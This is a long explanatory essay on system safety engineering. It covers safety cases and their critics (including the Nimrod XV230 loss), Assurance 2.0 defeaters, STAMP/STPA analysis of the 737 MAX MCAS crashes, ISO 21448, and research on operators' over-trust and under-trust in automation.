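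Suppose a reviewer finds that the pilots in the simulator had used the aid for only an afternoon and knew the researchers would plant errors. The researchers repeat the trial with pilots who have flown with the aid for months, and these pilots miss one error in ten. The first trial no longer supports the claim about pilots, so the top claim, which depends on it, fails too.

The test approaches and the flight records are as good as before, but the argument fails because unnoticed errors are now ten times as common as the limit allows. The engineers could try to make the aid ten times as accurate, though they would need 300,000 test approaches to show it. They could add a separate check, such as a comparison with satellite navigation. They could also ask the regulator to accept a higher limit, and the diagram would at least make it clear what they were asking for.

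### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft designed in the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no fire suppression system. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for it the year before.

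Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer and later a judge, investigated the loss and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems did the first two phases of the safety case, and a Ministry of Defence team did the third. According to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard that destroyed XV230 was among them. In November 2004, while the work was under way, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

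*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) recalls that nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrods at their home base had helped to write the safety case, and that very few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation on a warm afternoon. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review as saying that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. But there had been fuel leaks during those 30 years, and the aircraft were getting older.

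The review found similar faults in other military safety cases. They were too long, gave trivial hazards as much attention as deadly ones, and were written by consultants who may never have seen the aircraft. Auditors checked whether people had followed the procedure, but seldom whether the argument was right. Cullen had heard much the same about railway safety cases while investigating the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London.

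Haddon-Cave nevertheless recommended keeping safety cases, and still calls them invaluable when used properly. The review proposed renaming them "Risk Cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety, and giving front-line crews and mechanics a major part in writing them. It also concluded that the loss would have been avoided if the Nimrod case had been prepared with proper skill and care. That is plausible, since fuel lines next to very hot pipes are a familiar hazard. But this supports safety cases only when they are done well, and many of those the Ministry of Defence had been getting were poor.

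### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, who had investigated the Therac-25, thinks the trouble lies in the task of writing a safety case, which *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines as an argument for why a system is safe. People who set out to show that something is true tend to look for evidence in its favour and explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. An engineer who has to argue that the landing aid is safe will be pleased when pilots catch all 300 errors, and may not think to ask how long they had been using it.

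Leveson also objects to leaving assurance until the design is finished. Changing the design is expensive by then, so engineers have a strong incentive to find an argument for leaving it alone. Supporters answer that the safety case should be developed alongside the design, as Kelly recommends, and Habli and colleagues dispute that companies always write safety cases at the end. They take confirmation bias more seriously than this objection, as does *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), which notes that Leveson's criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's.

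Diagrams may make the bias worse. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, Squair (2014) points to experiments on fault trees that began in the 1970s. In the best known, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree for a car that would not start. When the researchers left out whole branches, people barely noticed how much was missing. Squair sees no reason why GSN should avoid this problem. Haddon-Cave, who has seen GSN charts several yards long, warns of "false comfort in complexity".

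Wilkinson, who helped to develop the offshore regime at HSE, replies that a strong regulator is the remedy for confirmation bias. HSE's inspectors did challenge operators, and by March 1995 they had raised 588 issues that could have stopped HSE from accepting a safety case. But the Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave criticised for approving work it had not properly checked. An outside reviewer helps only if it has enough time, expertise and independence to reject a safety case.

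Leveson's preferred comparison is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight, which has an excellent record and does not use safety cases. Wilkinson objects that the Navy runs a few classes of similar boats, so it can write detailed rules that nobody could write for North Sea oil platforms. This seems right, but it also means the best method may depend on the industry. Civil aviation, with a few large manufacturers and decades of shared standards, is perhaps closer to the submarines than to the platforms.

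### Assurance 2.0 and the search for defeaters

Robin Bloomfield, who helped develop structured safety cases at Adelard, and John Rushby have tried to make doubt part of the method. Their approach, Assurance 2.0, requires anyone writing a case to search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument could be wrong. Misleading guidance is a hazard because it could hurt people on the aircraft, whereas the pilots' inexperience in the simulator trial is a defeater because it undermines a reason for believing that the aircraft is safe.

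The landing aid's argument has another defeater, which would remain even if the first simulator trial had been sound. A low sun behind the runway could dazzle the camera and the pilot at the same time. Suppose that half of the aid's errors happen in low sun, and that pilots miss half of those. These errors alone would go unnoticed on one approach in 40,000:

1/10,000 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/40,000

This is 25 times the limit. The aid would still make only one error in 10,000 approaches, and pilots could have caught 99 out of 100 errors in a simulator trial that seldom included low sun. The mistake is to assume that pilots notice errors equally well in all conditions. Low sun is a shared cause of failure, like the single tank feeding two hydraulic pumps.

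Once engineers have found a defeater, they have to defeat it. They might show by testing that the aid withdraws its guidance whenever the sun dazzles the camera, or they might forbid its use on approaches into a low sun. They record the defeater and their answer so that later reviewers don't have to start again. They can also write a countercase, a full argument that the top claim is false, and see how well it stands up. Squair wanted something similar, and would have more faith in safety cases written to argue that the system was unsafe.

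Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, judge a case in four ways. They check whether the smaller claims, if true, establish the top one, and only then estimate how likely those claims are to be true. They examine the defeaters, and finally consider the doubts nobody could resolve and the risk these leave. The goal is an "indefeasible" argument. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, explains that this means considering everything that could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information could change the assessment.

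Assurance 2.0 answers part of Leveson's criticism well, because it makes finding flaws an explicit part of the job. But a team cannot verify that no unknown fact would change its mind, so it stops looking when it runs out of ideas, time or money. The people searching for defeaters may also work for the company that wants approval. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Assurance 2.0 may reduce that bias, but this is a prediction about how engineers behave and would have to be tested.

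### Whether safety cases improve safety

The most detailed figures come from the North Sea, in HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). HSE compared the risks that operators had calculated for 13 installations before and after the improvements promised in their safety cases. The expected number of deaths fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the fall.

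These figures were predictions rather than counts of actual deaths. The operators and their contractors had done the calculations, and a company that has just promised improvements to its regulator has an interest in showing that they will work. Some of the planned improvements were not yet in place. HSE also warned that the regulations were probably not the only reason for the reduction, because companies had been making changes since Piper Alpha and some were rebuilding old platforms for commercial reasons.

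The physical changes that followed HSE's questions are harder to dismiss. One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform, and another agreed to protect the route to the lifeboats from heat. One owner could not show that its drilling rig's risks were tolerable and withdrew the rig from the British market. But the regulations had cost the industry roughly £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, and inspectors with the power to close a rig might have obtained many of the same changes without a written argument.

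HSE also commissioned surveys from Aberdeen University. Managers at 21 companies generally approved of safety cases, though many complained about paperwork, and nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Of 1,102 offshore workers who returned a questionnaire, 72% felt more confident that companies were controlling the risks. But almost a quarter of the workers thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE, so their confidence is weak evidence of the quality of the arguments.

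In 2003 the consultancy Vectra reviewed the literature for HSE. Its review, which Wilkinson quotes, found good support for the view that safety cases help companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never before examined their operations so systematically. Opinions were more divided on whether safety cases were worth the cost. Leveson had claimed that offshore oil and some other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates, but Wilkinson could find no source for this and thought the published North Sea data did not support it.

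Habli and colleagues say the overall evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. Their judgment is more credible because they work at York, where GSN was developed. The main study they found relied on earlier literature and interviews with practitioners, and other reports were little more than detailed anecdotes about successful projects. Better evidence is hard to get because major accidents are rare, companies keep their safety cases private, and no company will pay to develop the same aircraft twice so that researchers can compare methods. Most other safety methods have the same problem. Habli and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare safety cases with other ways of spending the same money, and to observe how engineers use them.

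So far, there is reasonable evidence that writing a safety case for a demanding regulator makes companies find hazards they had missed, but much less evidence that the argument itself, or the diagram, adds to what a thorough hazard analysis and a good inspector would achieve.

### Claims about other properties

The top claim in a GSN argument can be about properties other than safety. Engineers use the broader term "assurance case" for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. Security was an early addition, and Bloomfield and Rushby's method applies to any critical property of a system or procedure. Other researchers have since written assurance arguments about whether a system is ethically acceptable, and AI companies have begun to consider safety cases for their most capable models.

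For the landing aid, engineers could replace the top claim with "Pilots who use the aid keep the skill of landing by eye". They could support it with regular simulator tests in which pilots land without the aid, and reviewers could look for defeaters, such as pilots practising just before each test. Engineers could also make the top claim "The aid is fair", but to write the next row they would have to decide whom the aid might treat unfairly and how much unfairness would be acceptable.

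## Safety as control of a whole system, from 2004

A safety case can only deal with hazards that somebody has found, and fault trees encourage engineers to look for them in parts that might break. But serious accidents can also happen when every part works as specified. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes a chemical plant in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water to a reactor. The programmers had instructions to make the computer sound an alarm and leave the controls unchanged if anything in the plant went wrong. One day, the computer had just added catalyst and was starting to increase the cooling water when a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. The computer sounded the alarm and left the water running slowly, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

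*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an airliner on which software let the thrust reversers open only when the aircraft was on the ground. The software detected this partly from how fast the wheels were spinning. On a very wet runway the wheels slid instead of turning, so the pilots could not open the reversers and the aircraft ran off the end. More reliable parts would not have prevented the accident, because the software did what its programmers intended. A bad requirement has no failure rate that an engineer could enter in a fault tree, even if one calls it a kind of failure.

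### STAMP: safety as constraints that someone has to enforce

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers start with constraints, conditions the system must always satisfy. In the chemical plant, cooling water had to be flowing whenever catalyst was. The software therefore had to open the water valve before the catalyst valve, but nobody had told the programmers this. In STAMP, an accident means that the controls did not enforce a constraint, which can happen because a part broke or for other reasons.

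A controller can be a program, a pilot or a manager. It needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to find out what the process is doing, and a model of how the process works. A thermostat has all four: a target temperature, a switch for the heating, a thermometer, and a rule that heating makes the room warmer. Accidents often begin when the model no longer matches reality. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a panel indicated that a valve had moved when it hadn't, because the designers had wired the indicator to show only that power had reached the valve.

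Leveson arranges the controllers in layers. Software controls the machinery, operators supervise the software, managers set the operators' procedures and budgets, regulators supervise the company, and legislators decide what powers and money the regulators have. Commands pass down through laws, standards and instructions, and information comes back up through test results, incident reports and, when those fail, accidents. Either can arrive too late. A new standard, for example, may take years to write.

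The 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, shows why Leveson wants investigators to look at all the layers. The pilot asked to approach over a radio beacon called Rozo and typed "R" into the flight computer. The computer selected a different beacon, Romeo, and turned the aircraft towards mountains. Leveson lists seven ways to explain the link between the pilot's request and the typed "R", including a crew in a hurry, an airline that had not warned its pilots about duplicate names, and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. All seven are plausible, so an investigator's choice of only one may reflect whom they want to blame more than what would prevent another crash.

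### The 737 MAX accidents

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s. When the wings met the air at a steep angle, the new engines tended to lift the nose further. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots can also adjust, or "trim", the stabiliser with electric switches. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS acted only when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If they trimmed the nose back up and the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

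On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots trimmed it back up each time, but only partly the last few times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right one. That aircraft also crashed, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the total deaths to 346.

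### The four steps of STPA

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis method based on STAMP. The version here is much shorter than a real analysis, and it uses knowledge of how the flights ended.

In the first step, the analysts ask stakeholders which losses they cannot accept. For the 737 MAX, two are enough: people die or are injured, and the aircraft is destroyed or damaged. The analysts then list the hazards, which must be states of the whole system, such as the aircraft being so far out of trim that the pilots cannot hold it level. A broken sensor does not count as a hazard because it is a possible cause of one, and analysts who start from causes tend to miss other causes. Finally, they restate the hazard as a constraint, which here is that the pilots must always be able to hold the aircraft level.

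Leveson and Thomas let analysts count as a loss anything a stakeholder finds unacceptable, including damage to reputation or a leak of sensitive information, and the remaining steps stay the same. That flexibility is one reason researchers have since tried STPA on AI models. STPA is designed to widen the search for causes of harm, but the kinds of harm it covers depend on which losses analysts list in the first step. The method doesn't help them decide whether, say, a pilot's loss of skill belongs on the list.

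**Step 2: the control structure.** The analysts draw who controls what, and what information each controller gets back:

| Controller | What it can do | Information it gets |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | Set standards, approve or ground the aircraft | Boeing's safety assessments, accident reports |
| Boeing | Design the aircraft, write its manuals | Simulator tests, reports from airlines |
| Airline | Train pilots, repair aircraft | Reports from pilots and mechanics |
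| Pilots | Pull the control column, trim, switch off the electric trim | Instruments, alerts, the feel of the column |
| MCAS | Move the stabiliser | Wing angle from one sensor, flap position, speed |

The drawing alone can reveal a flaw. This one shows that MCAS can move a surface that affects the whole aircraft, but gets the wing's angle to the airflow from only one sensor.

**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analysts consider four ways in which it could lead to a hazard. They treat people in the same way as software:

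| | MCAS moves the nose down | Pilots switch off the electric trim |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The wing angle is too steep and MCAS does nothing | MCAS is acting wrongly and the pilots leave the trim on |
| Wrong | The wing angle is normal | The trim is working and the pilots need it |
| Mistimed | MCAS acts only after the aircraft has stalled | The aircraft is already too far out of trim to hold level easily |
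| Wrong duration | MCAS continues until the pilots cannot hold the nose up | Not applicable, since flicking a switch has no duration |

The Lion Air pilots left the trim on. The Ethiopian pilots apparently switched it off, but by then they had to keep pulling hard on the column to stay level. The flight data suggest that someone switched the trim back on about half a minute before the crash, and that MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

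In **step 4**, the analysts identify scenarios, which are reasons why each unsafe action might happen. MCAS would move the nose down at a normal wing angle if the one sensor it used read too high, because its program did not compare that reading with the other sensor's. It would do so repeatedly because the program did not limit the number of times.

Pilots might leave the trim on because they had not recognised the problem. The faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake, which normally warns of a stall, and triggered alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing tested its assumption that pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser by making the stabiliser move in a simulator. It didn't simulate the faulty sensor, so the test pilots had none of those alerts to deal with. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said that when several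 alarms went off at once, these crews did not respond as Boeing and the FAA had assumed.

Analysts also ask how a correct command could fail to have its usual effect. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped a runaway stabiliser, but MCAS overrode this safeguard on the MAX. As a result, pilots also had to trim by hand within the same three seconds that Boeing had allowed for pulling the column, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators cited in Satcom Guru's blog post *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019).

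Each scenario suggests a requirement. MCAS should compare both sensors, act only once for each event, and never move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the column. According to Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*, Boeing announced all three changes after the accidents.

### Whether STPA would have prevented the crashes

Lopes Rose applied STPA to the 737 MAX in a 2024 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*. Lopes Rose concludes that STPA helps engineers identify and check assumptions about pilots, which existing guidance does little to encourage. But Lopes Rose already knew what had gone wrong, and Leveson supervised the work. A conventional analysis could also have caught the reliance on a single sensor if Boeing had rated the hazard "Catastrophic".

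STPA's main advantage here is that analysts may not drop an unsafe action because a safeguard exists. Leveson and Thomas tell them to assume the worst case, in which the safeguard might not work. The NTSB describes three flights with this fault. On one of them, the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the crash, a different crew switched off the electric trim and landed. Boeing's assumption therefore had some basis, but only one of the three crews saved the aircraft. Even that crew switched the trim back on once, and the problem returned almost immediately.

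### Boeing, the FAA and delegated certification

Indonesia's investigators blamed a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and poor maintenance, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). Their final report lists nine contributing factors, and *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) notes that the disaster would not have happened without factors other than Boeing's role. In STAMP, such factors belong in the same diagram as the sensor because airlines and regulators are also controllers.

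The link between Boeing and the FAA deserves the most attention. US law allows the FAA to delegate much of its checking to a manufacturer's own employees, who act for the FAA while the manufacturer pays their salaries. The FAA does not have enough specialists to check everything itself, and Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best. But this means a regulator gets the information it needs to control a company through people whose careers depend on that company.

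The US House of Representatives investigated the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. According to Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the House found conflicts of interest, too much influence by Boeing over its own oversight, a culture of concealment, and financial pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo. Kroll, Smart and colleagues add in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) that Boeing pointed regulators to the successful use of MCAS on a military tanker, the KC-46. The airliner's version differed in important ways, and Boeing didn't tell pilots about the differences.

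None of this would appear in a fault tree of the trim system. STAMP gives engineers a place to record it, but recording it would not have given the FAA more staff or made Boeing more candid. The NTSB's seven recommendations were more concrete. They included better methods for checking assumptions about how pilots handle dangerous failures, and a similar reassessment of most other airliners (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019).

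### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas say that many evaluations have compared STPA with older methods, and that in all of them STPA found every scenario the others found, plus additional ones. They refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops on STAMP. In an early example, *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (2004), Leveson compared STPA with an existing fault tree for an aircraft collision avoidance system and judged STPA more complete. These claims need outside support because they come from STPA's inventors.

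Some studies have compared STPA with older methods. In 2015 Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner of the University of Stuttgart ran a controlled experiment in which 21 students applied STPA, fault trees and failure mode analysis to a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system. In failure mode analysis, engineers go through the parts one by one and ask how each could fail and what would happen next. The students found more software safety requirements with STPA but took longer, and they rated the three methods about equally easy to use. In 2019 Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with failure mode analysis on a car's collision avoidance system, and the two methods gave similar results. This is limited evidence, but it suggests that STPA has a moderate advantage that varies with the system.

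In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) describes the comparison she considers the most scientific and useful, which concerns a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, experts analysed its carbon dioxide removal system with HAZOP, a method in which a team asks what would happen if flow, pressure or temperature deviated from the plan, and recommended 436 actions. A hydrogen fire later revealed a flaw they had missed, involving a gas supply valve that needed to close when another part of the plant shut down. A separate team, who did not know about the fire, then applied STPA to the same design information and found the flaw, with less than half as many people and less than half the time as the HAZOP team.

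The design is good in that both teams were experienced and neither knew the answer. But the researchers chose a plant where HAZOP had already missed something important. To estimate how often each method misses things, they would also need plants where HAZOP had worked well, or at least plants chosen without regard to the result. The reference list appears to name John Thomas, co-author of the STPA handbook, as one of the study's authors. Leveson acknowledges that there are very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP and that the process industry needs more.

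### Probabilities, analysts and when to stop

STPA produces a list of scenarios without probabilities, so an engineer who has to show that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours can't do it with STPA. Leveson and Thomas reply that probabilities require random events, and that software and people do not behave randomly in that sense. Their argument is close to the position behind DO-178 for software, but it is less convincing for sensors and pumps, which have measurable failure rates.

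Leveson goes further and defines risk by how well the controls enforce the constraints, instead of by likelihood and severity. This measure has no unit, so it's hard to see how a company could use it to choose between two expensive improvements. Analysts can rank scenarios by how serious the losses are, but many scenarios end in a crash, so somebody still has to judge which of those are likely. Boeing's engineers might have put the MCAS scenarios near the bottom if they had ranked them while still believing that pilots would respond within three seconds.

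The two approaches can work together. *How STPA will propel safety analysis beyond its failure-bound paradigm*, a page advertising a white paper by Airbus's safety consultancy, Airbus Protect, proposes using STPA to find scenarios and then converting them into a model that engineers can use for calculations. This seems sensible for hardware, but a probability for the pilots' response would still need evidence from realistic trials.

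The results also depend on the analyst. Leveson and Thomas say that drawing a command as information, or the reverse, seldom matters, because a later step catches the same problem. They also say that the third step's checklist of four types of unsafe control action is provably complete. But that completeness does not carry over to the fourth step, where analysts have to think of reasons why an unsafe action might occur. A team that had never heard of the column safeguard would probably not ask whether MCAS overrode it. Leveson also complains that inexperienced STPA teams have spoiled some published comparisons with HAZOP, which supports the criticism that results depend on the analyst.

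STPA also has no clear stopping point. An analyst can always add another reason for a bad sensor reading, or another layer above the regulator. Leveson criticised older accident models for a similar problem, because investigators can always add an earlier event, so any "root cause" is just where they chose to stop. The handbook recommends drawing the boundary around the parts that the designers can influence, and beginning with no more than seven to ten hazards. This limits the system and the initial hazards, but not the number of scenarios. For example, the handbook gives an open-ended list of reasons why brakes might not receive a landing signal.

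*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) responds to both problems with a more formal way to construct scenarios, meant to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers look for gaps. A fixed format should make omissions easier to spot, much as the four types do at the third step. It still can't supply a fact that nobody on the team knows, which is also a problem in fault tree analysis.

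### ISO 21448: functions that work as designed but are not good enough

The car industry needed a standard for a similar problem. Its main safety standard for electronics, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a brake controller that stops working. But a camera can mistake a white lorry for bright sky without malfunctioning. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise because the intended function is inadequate, a subject it calls "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). ISO published the full standard in 2022, after a preliminary version in 2019.

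Engineers using it look for insufficiencies, such as a camera's poor contrast in glare, together with the triggering conditions that expose them, such as a low sun. They also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road. They then sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. For known hazardous situations, they can improve the function or restrict its use. They search for unknown ones through simulation, road tests and analysis, which can include STPA, until they can argue that few enough remain.

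In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before impact as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The driving function was inadequate for an ordinary road situation even though the sensors worked.

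Although ISO 21448 applies to road vehicles, the idea carries over to a camera-based landing aid that a low sun can dazzle. MCAS is a mixed case because a false sensor reading is a malfunction, which conventional analysis covers, but repeating a strong command after the pilots had countered it was part of the intended function. ISO 21448 is more specific than STPA about what to test, but unknown situations remain a problem because a test fleet may never encounter a dangerous one that occurs only once in 100 million kilometres.

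### Three layers of control outside and inside the product

Simon Burton, John McDermid and two colleagues at the University of York proposed a simpler picture of the organisations around a system. McDermid, Burton and colleagues (2021), in *Safer Complex Systems*, distinguish a governance layer, which includes regulation, a management layer for the running of individual systems, and a layer for tasks and technology. They look for what makes a system complex, what follows from that, and which failures can result. They also separate controls that people apply during design from those they apply in operation. Some of the 737 MAX's controls, or the ones it needed, would fit in like this:

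| Layer | During design | In operation |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Independent checks of Boeing's assumptions | Grounding the aircraft after a serious accident |
| Management | Time and authority for engineers to raise doubts | Pilot training and proper repairs |
| Task and technical | Two sensors and a limit on MCAS | Pilots switch off the electric trim |

The top right entry could have saved the people on the Ethiopian flight. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months later.

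STAMP already includes managers and regulators, so the three layers add little to the theory. Their advantage is that people who don't draw control loops can use them. The York team developed the framework from accidents in fields including aviation, healthcare and food supply, where often no single company designed the whole system. In September 2020, 131 people from 20 countries tried it in two online workshops and found it broadly helpful. Their response suggests that the framework is clear, but the workshops provide little evidence about whether it prevents accidents.

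McDermid and colleagues find that safety controls work where people use them, and that some industries have cut deaths for decades. They also think systems are becoming more complex faster than engineers and regulators can adapt. If so, safety depends more on the upper two layers, where a product's designers have the least influence. Boeing could have decided by itself to make MCAS compare two sensors, but it could not make an airline train its pilots well. When engineers rely on a control such as pilot training, they have to state it as an assumption, and someone has to keep checking that it is true.

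## Operators' trust in automation as a design requirement, from the 2000s

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a runaway stabiliser within seconds, and the invented safety case for the landing aid assumed that pilots miss at most one error in 100. Both assumptions concern what people do when a machine that is usually right goes wrong. Automation researchers had been studying this question for decades, and concluded that people's response depends partly on how much they trust the machine.

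### Over-trust, under-trust and calibration

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behavior, and one can occur without the other. A pilot may trust a landing aid but not use it because there is no time to set it up, or distrust it but use it anyway because of exhaustion.

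Over-trust leads people to misuse machines. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for at least a day before running aground. Under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, led some paper mill operators to reject automatic controllers that could have helped them.

A pilot's trust can be well calibrated on average but wrong in particular conditions. Suppose the landing aid is nearly perfect when the sun is high and poor when the sun is low. A pilot who has the same moderate trust in it at both times will check it too much at noon and too little in the evening. Lee and See therefore also ask whether trust rises and falls with capability, and whether it applies to the particular function and moment rather than to the machine as a whole.

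They describe three kinds of information that people base their trust on: what the machine has done so far, how it works, and what its designers built it for. A pilot who has just bought the landing aid has no experience of it and may rely mostly on the maker's description. Trust based only on a good record is especially fragile. A small fault with unpredictable effects damages trust more than a large but constant one, which people can learn to work around. Once operators stop using a machine, they may never find out that it has improved.

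Lee and See advise engineers to design for appropriate trust, "not greater trust". They call a machine trustworthy if it performs well and trustable if people can tell when to rely on it. These qualities can conflict because the best performance sometimes requires algorithms that users cannot understand. They suggest that a simpler, less capable machine is sometimes the better choice.

### Experiments on over-trust

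Raja Parasuraman and colleagues showed in the 1990s that people miss more failures of reliable automation when they have other work to do. In an earlier experiment, people whose only task was to watch the automation had caught almost all its failures. Parasuraman's group later found the same pattern with experienced pilots and with rarer faults. This matters for the landing aid because a pilot on final approach is never only watching a display. A simple partial remedy was to have people briefly take over the monitoring themselves. In one flight simulation, people who did so for ten minutes were substantially better at spotting failures afterwards.

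Choosing less complacent people may not improve failure detection. Lee and See cite a 1993 study in which participants who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of the failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. This may be because trusting people adjust their trust more readily when a machine's performance changes.

In the best-known experiment on over-trust, Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology had a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" lead each volunteer to a conference room. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a hidden researcher steered the robot, and for some volunteers it first went into the wrong room and circled there twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the conference room door, the robot pointed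 them towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, though half had watched it perform badly a few minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up studies, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

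Thirteen out of thirteen is striking, but with so few people the true share could be as low as about 80%. Most of the volunteers were students, and they knew they were in some kind of study. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports the researchers' own alternative explanations: the participants may have sensed they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought following the robot was part of the task. The experiment is good evidence that a few visible mistakes do not reliably put people off a machine, but much weaker evidence about what they would do in a real fire.

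Accidents suggest that over-trust also occurs outside the laboratory. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg had a person behind the wheel to supervise it, and the NTSB found that automation complacency, a form of over-trust, was a major factor. In November 2026, an American safety committee for private and other non-airline flying warned that over-reliance on autopilots and fading hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes into terrain, according to *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026).

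### Why crews learn to ignore a good detector

Under-trust can arise even when a warning system is very accurate. Suppose that a detector catches 99% of dangers and gives a false alarm on 1% of safe flights, and that the danger is present on one flight in 10,000. In a million flights:

Dangerous flights: 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100, of which the detector catches 99

Safe flights: 999,900, of which 1% produce a false alarm, or 9,999

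Share of alarms that are right: 99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

About 99 in 100 of the detector's alarms are false because safe flights far outnumber dangerous ones. A pilot who makes 500 flights a year would hear about five false alarms a year and meet the danger once in 20 years, after about 100 false alarms.

Catching every danger would hardly change the share of alarms that are right. To make half of them right, engineers would have to cut false alarms about a hundredfold, to one in 10,000 safe flights. This could be worth doing even if the detector then caught only 90% of dangers. If crews responded to half of the first detector's alarms and all of the second's, then in a million flights the first would help them on about 50 dangerous ones and the second on 90. These response rates are invented, but the example shows why engineers can't judge a warning system by its detector alone.

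Crews would still be wrong to ignore the alarm, because a 1% chance of hitting a mountain justifies a climb that takes a minute and some fuel. But people who have heard a hundred false alarms may not make that comparison in the few seconds available. Lee and See cite research in which people complied more with more urgent warnings, even when many were false. However, a system that gives five urgent false warnings a year may also annoy pilots enough that they switch it off.

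### The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system

Older F-16s had a warning system of this kind, which told the pilot to pull up. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, often because the pilot has blacked out in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up, or concentrated too long on a target. A pilot writing for the military aviation site Fighter Sweep recalls that the warning worked, though usually late or at very low altitude, and with some nuisance alarms. It could not help a pilot who was unconscious. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, concluded that any further large fall in accidents would require a system that takes control, flies the aircraft out of danger and hands control back.

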